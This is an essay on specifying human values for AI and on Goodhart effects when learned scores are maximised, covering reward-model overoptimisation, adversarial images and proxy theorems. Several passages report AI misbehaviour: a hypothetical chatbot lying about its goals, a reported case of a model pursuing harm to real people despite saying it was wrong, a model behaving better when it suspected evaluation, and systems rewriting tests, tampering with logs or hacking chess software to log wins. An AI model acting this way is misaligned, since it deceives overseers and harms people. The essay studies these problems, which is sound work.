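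A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can design training to correct any kind of mistake they choose. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, then bad conduct is penalised as much as factual error, and the corrections become subtler as the machine's mistakes do. For example, a machine that has learned never to lie can then learn when a lie would be justified. This is a good description of how developers train present systems. The defender replied with the example of a machine whose real goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which believes that it will get to calculate more of them if it does what its trainers want. It gives the same answers as a machine with the intended goal, so the training has nothing to correct.

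That reply shows that training on behaviour can't rule out such a machine, which resembles the earlier point about sortings that agree on every training image. The example doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a machine.

### Language models and the old worry

Language models gave the argument a real example. If asked whether residents in a drugged stupor are happy in the sense their families care about, a current chatbot will explain at length why they are not. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that such answers from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that year, should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic.

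Barnett granted that these researchers had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. But they had also said it would be hard to specify a function for a machine to maximise that ranks outcomes about as people would. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction leaves out everything else he cares about.

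A machine could understand human values without giving people a usable function for judging outcomes, because it might lie or stay silent when someone consults it. GPT-4 did answer, in text that anybody could read and check, and Barnett thought its judgements of good and bad outcomes were approaching those of an average person. It also usually carried out requests as the user meant them. Barnett claimed that developers now had something close to the function that MIRI's researchers had thought hard to get, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

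In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had always thought it was straightforward in theory to make a machine know things, but hard to shape what it prefers. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because instilling any preference in a machine is unreliable, and the danger grows with the amount of detail that must be carried over correctly. Barnett replied that he had never claimed Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to make a machine know things.

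A third participant restated Barnett's position, and Barnett accepted the restatement as reasonably accurate. It said that the machine's preferences no longer need to contain a complicated account of what is good, because a short instruction to ask the language model will do. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short. Others thought the comparison unfair, since a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into the machine shares its knowledge and can follow its reasoning. The model's advice would indeed be much better, but something must still make the machine take it, and if the machine maximises the model's ratings, those ratings become another proxy objective.

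Stephen McAleese made a technical point relevant to Hibbard's old charge. Developers often start a reward model from a copy of a trained language model, so the reward model should contain all of the language model's knowledge. A highly intelligent planner paired with a crude recogniser is therefore a poor description of current practice. Having that knowledge doesn't guarantee that a reward model will score replies soundly, though, and some have scored harmful replies above harmless ones.

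Barnett's strongest argument is about timing. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he liked the line and said he would try to remember it. If machines had learned to understand people only just before they became too powerful to correct, the understanding would have come too late to use. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Developers have now had years to use that ability to train and supervise systems they can still switch off. A pessimist in the comments objected that modern networks are so opaque that nobody can read a system's goals from them.

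Several people also questioned the pessimists' confidence that such models don't care. One asked how anybody could know this, and what they would expect to see if it were false. Vojta Kovařík, who broadly shared Yudkowsky's view, gave up the claim. He thought current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful ones care robustly. Those models would need to have no competing goals, pursue what people want and not merely their approval, and keep doing so under far more optimisation pressure. This seems to be the best statement of the pessimists' position, because it predicts something about behaviour.

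### From understanding to conduct

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using an imaginary chatbot called Mink that is trained to delight its users. Human users are only one possible source of delighted conversation, and probably not the best one. *mink*, an index entry for the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the blog's review of the book, in which Mink "really wants perfect optimized partners" and lies about it. The example resembles the molecular smiley face, with conversation in place of faces, but Mink understands its users very well and uses that understanding to hide what it wants.

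The book's comparison with evolution supports the idea that such a gap is possible. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, had already pointed out that people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable do not stop using contraception. But language models, unlike evolution, start from a large stock of human writing. They already have human concepts when their later training begins, which may make it easier for that training to produce goals built from those concepts.

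The gap may also matter less for some designs. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that slightly wrong goals would be a serious problem in a machine that pursues long-term outcomes with enormous power, and proposes building systems that safely follow instructions instead. Such a system mainly needs to be strongly disposed to reject harmful options, so it can refuse to drug the tea even if it has a poor idea of happiness.

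Experiments can test whether present systems have that disposition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a chance to study it after July 2026, when Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to do something harmful to real people who had no part in the test it was taking. No harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. They let the model carry on with its task, and separately asked it about the same situation. As they added evidence that the people were real, the model said more often that going ahead would harm them and was outside its task, but its conduct in the task hardly changed. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and conduct, although its size depended on how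 the researchers worded the question.

So a model can give the right answer about an act and still commit it. This counts more against Barnett's later claim that language models usually do what people mean than against his original claim, which was about the quality of their answers. The model also differs considerably from Mink, because nothing in the experiment suggests that it had a hidden goal of its own. It was trying to finish the task it had been given. While working, it often concluded on bad grounds that the people were simulated, so it may not have taken into account what it readily said when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this.

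### What evidence would decide it?

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because a machine can understand happiness and pursue something else. Loosemore's version fails for the same reason, unless the machine already gives weight to what its programmers meant. Legg, Cannell and Barnett are right that a learned concept of happiness need not be crude and can be available early enough to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that having such a concept does not determine what a machine will pursue, but they have not shown that training usually produces a machine like Mink.

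Ordinary good behaviour from systems that people can still correct can't settle the question, because both sides expect it. The AI company Mechanize raised this difficulty in its reply to the book, and an annotated copy of the reply is on LessWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against anyone whose only checkable prediction is good behaviour until the day of the disaster. It has less force against Kovařík, who said he would become more optimistic if developers could build language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

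The AISI experiment suggests another test, which is to compare what a model says about an act with what it does when the act would help it finish a task, and to repeat the comparison as models become more capable and their tasks longer and less familiar. It would favour Barnett if the gap closed, and Soares if the gap stayed open or widened while the answers kept improving. The comparison only works if the model doesn't know it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that one newer model, Opus 5.5, behaved much better than its predecessors, but it also reasoned more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, which they think may explain part of the improvement. To get round this, researchers would need to look inside the network and check whether the concept it uses to answer questions about harm also influences what it chooses to do.

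## What happens when a learned score is pushed to its maximum?

A learned score is usually about right for ordinary cases, because people train it on them. Maximising the score means looking for the cases where it is highest, which include both the best cases and the ones the score overrates most.

Suppose the care home's managers want to repeat the happiest of last year's 365 afternoons, so they pick the one with the highest smile score. It probably was a good afternoon, but the light was probably also flattering and the most cheerful residents happened to sit near the camera. Every afternoon's score contains some error. The errors mostly cancel out when the scores are averaged over the year, but not when the managers pick the highest score, because a large upward error makes an afternoon more likely to be picked.

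### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional mechanism and list three others. It is the simplest of the four and the only unavoidable one, because every inexact measure contains some error to select for. It is also fairly mild, since the winning afternoon is still likely to be better than average, just not as good as its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means discounting each score by its likely error. This corrects the managers' expectations but won't usually change their choice, because if every afternoon's score is equally unreliable, the highest one is still the best bet.

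The extremal mechanism appears when a search leaves the range in which people observed the relationship between the sign and happiness. Ten minutes of laughter at a comedy shows that a resident is enjoying herself, but six hours of it means she needs medical help. Here the relationship itself changes at the extreme. In other cases it stays the same, but the recogniser has learned a crude version that was accurate enough for ordinary faces. A rule like "the higher the corners of the mouth, the happier the person" works on family photographs but gives its top score to a curve that no face could make.

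Both of these can happen when somebody only chooses among existing options, but the causal mechanism requires somebody to intervene. Residents smile because they are happy, so producing the smile in some other way does not change how happy they are. The system could paralyse their faces into smiles, or it could edit the number in the log, as a teacher might change a grade without teaching anything.

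The adversarial mechanism involves another person with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If the care home paid staff a bonus for every frown that turned into a smile, an employee could upset the residents each morning and then comfort them in front of the camera.

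The mechanisms often occur together, but distinguishing them helps classify the earlier examples. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are an extremal failure, and Bostrom's frozen faces are a causal failure.

### How much of a high score is real?

We can work out the regressional mechanism exactly in a simple case. Let V be how well an afternoon really went, E the recogniser's error, and S = V + E the score. Suppose that V and E are independent, so you can't predict the error from how good the afternoon was, and that each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary afternoon then has a true value near 0, and about one afternoon in 430 scores 4 or more.

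Many combinations of V and E add up to 4, and they are not equally likely. The probability density of a combination is proportional to

e^(−(V² + E²)/2)

If the afternoon's true value V was 4 and the error E was 0, then V² + E² = 16. If both were 2, the sum is 8. The even split is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the afternoon being as good as it looks. The formula is symmetric in V and E, so on average each makes up half of the score, and the expected true value at a score of 4 is 2.

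Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. When both averages are zero, it is

expected V at score s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With a better recogniser, whose error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would mean an expected true value of 3.2. In every case the true value falls short of the score but keeps rising with it. Anyone maximising this score would be disappointed, but would never be wrong to keep going.

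That reassuring result depends on the shape of the error. Keep its average at 0 and its variance at 1, but give it a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much less rare than under a bell curve. A convenient choice is the density

f(E) = 2 / (π(1 + E²)²)

A normally distributed error essentially never reaches 10, but this one does about once in 5,000 afternoons, perhaps when a reflection on the camera lens looks like a crowd of grinning faces.

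Now consider an afternoon that scores 10. If that score were split evenly between true value and error, the true value would be 5, and only one afternoon in about 3.5 million is that good. An average afternoon with an error of 10 is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, the even split would be more likely by a factor of about 70 billion.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
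|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy tail hardly matters, and someone who checked only ordinary afternoons would find the recogniser excellent. Beyond that, the extra score is nearly all error. A score caused by a rare, very large error carries almost no information about the afternoon, so the best guess for the afternoon returns to the average, 0.

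*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to the average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. The paper also shows that in the heavy-tailed case, a tuned model can receive an enormous reward while being no more useful than the original, even if developers penalise differences between the two.

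### When pushing is useless and when it does harm

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examined how the correlation between a score and the true value changes among top scorers as the cut-off gets stricter. They distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where the correlation falls to about zero and raising the score further is useless, from a strong one, where the correlation turns negative and raising the score further does harm.

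In one of their cases, selecting for higher scores eventually stops helping at all. The true value lies between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless: however large an error already is, the expected additional error is the same. Above a certain cut-off, raising the minimum score therefore doesn't change the distribution of true values among the items that meet it.

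Power-law errors, which have heavy tails, behave differently. The higher the threshold such an error has passed, the further beyond it the error is on average. Something with a low true value needs a larger error to reach a given score, so if it does reach that score, it tends to exceed it by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to things with low true values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used this to produce a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, selecting more strictly than about the top half could be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no measure of happiness comes near. The guide applies to errors with power-law tails and would be far stricter than necessary for normally distributed errors.

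Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) changed the definitions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call the normal case benign because the expected true value keeps rising, even though the correlation among top scorers falls to zero. They keep "strong" for cases where the expected true value falls to its lowest possible level. The heavy-tailed column in the table is strong by the 2024 definition, because raising the score from 3 to 10 loses most of the benefit. By the 2025 definition it is only weak, since the expected true value never drops below the average.

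Making things worse than average requires the error and the true value to be related, and the assumption that they are independent is hard to defend for happiness. Sedating the residents lowers their wellbeing and makes the recogniser overrate it at the same time. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the normal case shows what this can do. If c is the covariance between the true value and the error, which is negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, then at high scores

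expected V ≈ s × (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c)

As long as the true value varies more than the error, this stays positive. But take a true value with variance 1, an error with variance 4 and a covariance of −1.5. The fraction is then −0.25, so a score of 4 means an expected true value of −1. There is no heavy tail anywhere in this example, and pushing does harm from the start. (Limited resources can create the same link between score and harm, because whatever a machine spends on smiles it takes from something else.)

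El-Mhamdi and Hoang also proved that, in the worst case, the expected true value falls without limit even though the errors average zero at every level of the true value. This happens if the recogniser makes its largest errors about the worst situations.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated something closer to a real product, a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The designers' test measured users' satisfaction but underestimated how easily they became addicted. Across 100,000 possible settings of the recommender, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The best setting would have produced a real satisfaction of 56,539, but the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, produced only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang did not offer this toy model as evidence about actual recommenders, but it shows that a measure can correlate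 well with its target overall and still be badly wrong at its maximum.

### What the highest-scoring images look like

Yudkowsky's smiley-face claim was about a maximum, so researchers can test it by searching for the images that a trained network scores highest.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on networks that were then close to the best available. One had learned from 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseballs. Another read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random, keeps whichever version scores highest for each category, and repeats. In some runs the algorithm changed individual pixels, and in others it used a method that tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

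On digits, the search needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence but that look to people like static or abstract patterns. High confidence was harder to reach with a network trained on photographs. After 20,000 rounds of changing pixels, the median confidence was only about 22%, although 45 categories had an image above 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the network's confidence in real photographs. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, which the same method can produce when people select the images.

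The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce the features that distinguish a category from the other 999, so it left out the rest of the object. It also tended to repeat these features many times, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the confidence usually dropped a little. None of the categories was "smile", but a picture full of repeated fragments is fairly close to what Yudkowsky had described.

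Nguyen and colleagues suggested an explanation that fits the extremal mechanism. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each category, and real photographs occupy only a small part of each region. An image in the "baseball" region can be far from the border with any other category and also far from every real photograph of a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by labelling the fooling images as fakes and retraining the network. This failed on digits, even after 15 rounds of adding the latest fakes to the training set. It worked better on photographs, where the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the method that made the fakes; it classified as fakes 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with that method. In the care home, a recogniser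 retrained like this might ignore both the footage of laughing strangers and a real resident laughing at the television.

Other training methods have done better. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT used a classifier trained on photographs with small, deliberately confusing alterations. When they changed an image step by step to raise its score for a category, the result usually looked to people like a member of that category. This supports Hibbard's view that nonsensical top-scoring inputs are a fault that engineers can reduce. But as an image classifier gets better at recognising happy people, its highest-scoring input only becomes more like a perfect photograph of a happy person, and a machine can make such a picture without anyone being happy.

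Researchers in those experiments searched for high-scoring images directly, but a trained generator can find the same kind of error by itself. In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an image generator based on how a second network judged its pictures. When they asked for a particular number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and the second network accepted these pictures. The equivalent for happiness would be a picture of a miserable man labelled "happy".

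### The highest-scoring words

Reward models, which score text, are closer than image classifiers to what developers now use to steer AI systems. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly downloadable reward models to score answers to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They scored every possible one-token answer, so they could not have missed the highest-scoring one. A token is a word or a fragment of text, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

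The top-ranked words were sensible, though a reader could disagree with them. One model ranked "LOVE" first, followed by "felicity" and other forms of "love", with "wonder" and "hope" not far behind. Another model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

There are too many longer answers to try them all, so the researchers started with a row of x's and repeatedly swapped tokens for others that raised the score. One of the best answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another ends in a jumble of congratulations, enjoyment and bliss. These strings contain the kind of words found in a warm reply but don't form one, much as the evolved baseball has the stitching but no ball. Formatting also affected the score. The model that scored a bare "LOVE" at about 4.6 scored it at about 9.0 with two asterisks on either side, the usual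 way of marking bold text.

The difference between the one-word and longer answers suggests that the range of the search matters as much as the quality of the score. Among 256,000 fragments, hardly anything beats "love" as an answer. There are far more possible 20-token strings, and many of them have more of whatever the model learned to reward.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where more than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. The models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the users' ranking, and 0.55 with one another, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and the users ranked "Universe" first. Some disagreement between the models and the users was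 to be expected, because the users were not a representative group and saw pictures that the models did not.

But some of the errors look systematic. People ranked "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that such terms are overrepresented in the training examples that people rejected as harmful. Such errors do not average out over many answers, and a system that maximised the score would learn to avoid mentioning whole groups of people.

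Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy tails in the errors of two reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, one model's scores looked normal and the other's were ambiguous. The best string found in a targeted search for high scores got only about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot's ordinary passages, even though the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely ever to write it. These results suggest light tails, which is somewhat reassuring. But the tests used scores, since nobody can observe the errors directly, and Kwa and colleagues thought that in practice the errors probably do depend on the true value. As the example with a negative covariance showed, light tails don't help much if that dependence is strong.

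### The overoptimisation curves

None of these searches measured how quality changes as a system gradually improves its score. Measuring this requires a true value to compare with the score at every step, and getting that value from people is expensive because measuring small differences takes a great many ratings.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing the human raters with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and compared pairs of answers 100,000 times. The researchers used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then pushed a language model towards high scores on one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

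They pushed in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To put the amount of pushing on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

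With d as the square root of KL, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α mostly reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gold score is back at its starting value.

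For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 (round numbers, not measured ones), the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Modest selection is very useful in this example. The score returns to its starting value only at d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million answers.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Those predictions are much better evidence for the formula than its fit to the original data, because curves commonly fit the data they were chosen to match.

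As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than guessing. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, and it did not exploit the proxy any more than the smaller model did.

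Normal errors that are independent of the true value cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that their reward models must have errors of another kind or that another mechanism was involved, and thought the extremal mechanism was mostly responsible. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

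The weakness of the design is that the gold score came from another reward model of the same general type, which was trained on human ratings and had its own errors. The experiment measured how far the proxy departs from the gold model as the proxy's score is optimised, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. If the gold model overrated flattery, for instance, a proxy that learned to reward flattery would look accurate. The real peak could therefore come earlier than the measured one, so the curve's shape is more reliable than its position.

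### Newer systems

Later research has mostly confirmed that a learned score can be pushed too far, but the failures it describes are different. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that current models rarely collapse into gibberish. They tend to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are too long, too deferential or too neatly formatted. For image generators, the survey lists high-contrast artefacts among the superficial features that remain when a complicated preference is reduced to a single number. These failures are more like the heap of warm words than the static that fooled the digit reader, and they are harder to catch because a person glancing at the output may like it too.

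The finding that larger language models do not exploit a proxy more has held up less well. It came from two models, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might fail once systems could manipulate the proxy deliberately. The 2026 survey describes systems that rewrite the tests they have to pass or tamper with the logs of their performance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a strong chess program. When the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game so that it recorded a win. The smooth curves describe a system that drifts towards a proxy's errors, and they are of little use for predicting the behaviour of one that can alter how its score is recorded.

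Maier and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that nobody can predict where pushing the score higher will start to do harm. They argue that this point depends on the tail of the score's error distribution, and that working out the error would require a formula for what people really want. They regard the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want a firm limit on how hard developers optimise.

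They are right that the tail is unknown, but that is no reason to assume the worst, and the only reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined gave some sign of light tails. The overoptimisation curves also show that a breaking point can be predicted from weaker optimisation, at least when only one optimisation method is used and the system can't interfere with the score. But Gao and colleagues could make their predictions only because they had the gold score to compare with the proxy. To find the same point for happiness, somebody would have to keep measuring how the residents are actually doing, using a measure that the system isn't trying to maximise.

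## When does maximising a proxy leave things worse than before?

The scores in the last section went wrong because they contained errors. A proxy with no errors can also do harm if it leaves out something people care about. Suppose the care home's system could measure exactly how happy each resident felt. It would still not measure their health, privacy or friendships, and it might neglect these to make residents happier.

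In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a simple mathematical model of this problem. They described the world as a list of features that people want more of, such as happiness or health. Each feature has a floor, or lowest possible level. Raising one feature without lowering another always uses more of a limited supply of resources, so eventually one feature can rise only if another falls. The proxy counts some of the features and ignores the rest, and a machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

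They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level, however the machine searches. Suppose the care home's system counts only happiness and seems to have raised it as far as it will go, but the residents' mobility is still above its lowest level because a physiotherapist visits on Thursdays. The system could shorten the visit slightly and spend the savings on raising happiness further, so happiness was not yet at its maximum. The same argument applies however little mobility is left, so happiness can reach its maximum only when mobility is at its lowest level.

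Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and value the site at the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. In a simulation, the site's total value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. This happened whichever two features the proxy counted.

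Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero. The best possible site has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A site that starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6 for each of the others totals 18. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

### Happiness and beauty

An ignored feature at its floor isn't always a loss, because some things aren't worth what they cost. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, set out to find when it is one. In his main example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. The value of the world is x + y, and the limits are

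2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

Each further step in the same direction uses more of the budget of 20, because the amounts used are powers of 2. Raising happiness from 1 to 2 uses 2 units, but raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8.

The best world therefore has equal amounts of happiness and beauty. If happiness were higher, the last bit of it would use more of the budget than the same amount of extra beauty, so trading some happiness for beauty would raise the total. When x and y are equal, each can use 10 units of the budget, so both are log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and the world's value is about 6.64.

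Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure and the machine maximises happiness alone. It reduces beauty to 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 unit, and uses the other 19 for happiness. Happiness reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25. With beauty at 0, the world's total value is also about 4.25.

Whether this is worse than before depends on where the world started. If it started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, the world loses 1.75. If it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4, it gains 0.25, even though all the beauty is gone.

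The loss from (3, 3) comes late. Suppose the machine leaves beauty alone until the budget runs out, and after that gives up only as much as it has to:

| Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Until happiness reaches 4, the world is at least as good as it was at the start. Gaining the last quarter of a point of happiness then lowers beauty by two points. By the end, beauty is falling 19 times as fast as happiness is rising.

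### What has to be true for things to get worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition for guaranteed harm, which Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value, ignoring the floors for the moment, the feasible worlds worth at least that much must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world keeps changing in the same direction, it must eventually become either infeasible or worth less than that level.

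If this condition holds and the floor under an ignored feature is low enough, maximising the proxy pushes the value of the world below any given level. In Neth's example, suppose the floor under beauty is −10 instead of 0. The machine will lower beauty to −10 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the world will be worth about −5.7. With a floor of −100, the world will be worth about −95.7, and happiness will be practically no higher.

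Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real floors may not be low enough for the harm to occur. His example satisfies Compactness with the floor at zero, but maximising happiness from (2, 2) leaves the world better off because the floor prevents the machine from doing more damage.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every scale of value that has a lowest point. If no world can be worth less than zero, the set of feasible worlds worth at least zero includes every feasible world, even those with beauty at minus a million, so the set is unbounded. But value can still fall on such a scale. Neth converts x + y to a scale from 0 to 1, using 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which ranks the worlds exactly as before. Going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still lowers the value, from about 0.998 to 0.986, although Compactness now fails.

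Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every best achievable world has more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy ignores. Maximising the proxy pushes all the ignored features to their minimum, so it can't lead to a best world. Neth supports this condition with an analogy to bargaining: if the features were people dividing a fixed budget, a good settlement would give something to at least one person who had no representative.

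Maximising a proxy can miss the best world and still improve on the present one, and most people would settle for that. The Actual Balance condition therefore compares outcomes with the present world. It holds if some feature the proxy ignores is above its floor now, and every feasible world with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. This assumes that the world already contains something valuable that the proxy leaves out, and that no amount of anything else would make up for losing all of it. If that is true, maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are now.

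In the happiness and beauty example, the best world without beauty is worth 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). The condition is easier to satisfy when the starting point is good, so a system that maximises happiness is more dangerous in a well-run care home than in a neglected one.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because little is left to prove once you accept that losing all of some uncounted thing would be worse than the present and that a maximiser will remove all of it. Designers can still use it to check a proxy, by considering what life would be like with none of each thing the proxy leaves out. If the residents lost all their health, they would die, which is obviously worse than the present. Perhaps everyone would accept losing the flower beds by the car park in exchange for what the proxy counts. Neth's conditions also require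 less precision than Compactness. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, so even people who doubt that wellbeing has an exact numerical scale can accept it.

### Counting everything, with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every feature people value can still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs those features differently than people would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising such a proxy always leads to a world in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. But there are many such worlds, and Cross and colleagues proved that each can result from maximising some proxy that values every feature. In their example, a restaurant manager trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction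 entirely.

In Neth's example we can calculate how wrong the weights have to be for maximising the proxy to leave things worse than before. Suppose the proxy counts both features but gives happiness w times the weight of beauty. The machine then divides the budget between happiness and beauty in the ratio w to 1.

| Weight on happiness, relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
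| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Designers starting from (3, 3) could give happiness up to four times its proper weight without making the world worse. In this example, including every feature with rough weights is much safer than leaving one out. But the tolerance depends on the shape of the limits. If happiness and beauty traded off one for one throughout, the slightest extra weight on happiness would eliminate beauty.

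Cross and colleagues prove a bleaker result about proxies in general. A proxy can closely match people's values in all but a tiny fraction of possible worlds and still rank the worst possible world highest, however close the match and however small the fraction. They construct such a proxy by taking people's true values and adding a very thin spike at the worst world. They admit that this proxy is "not particularly natural", and that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

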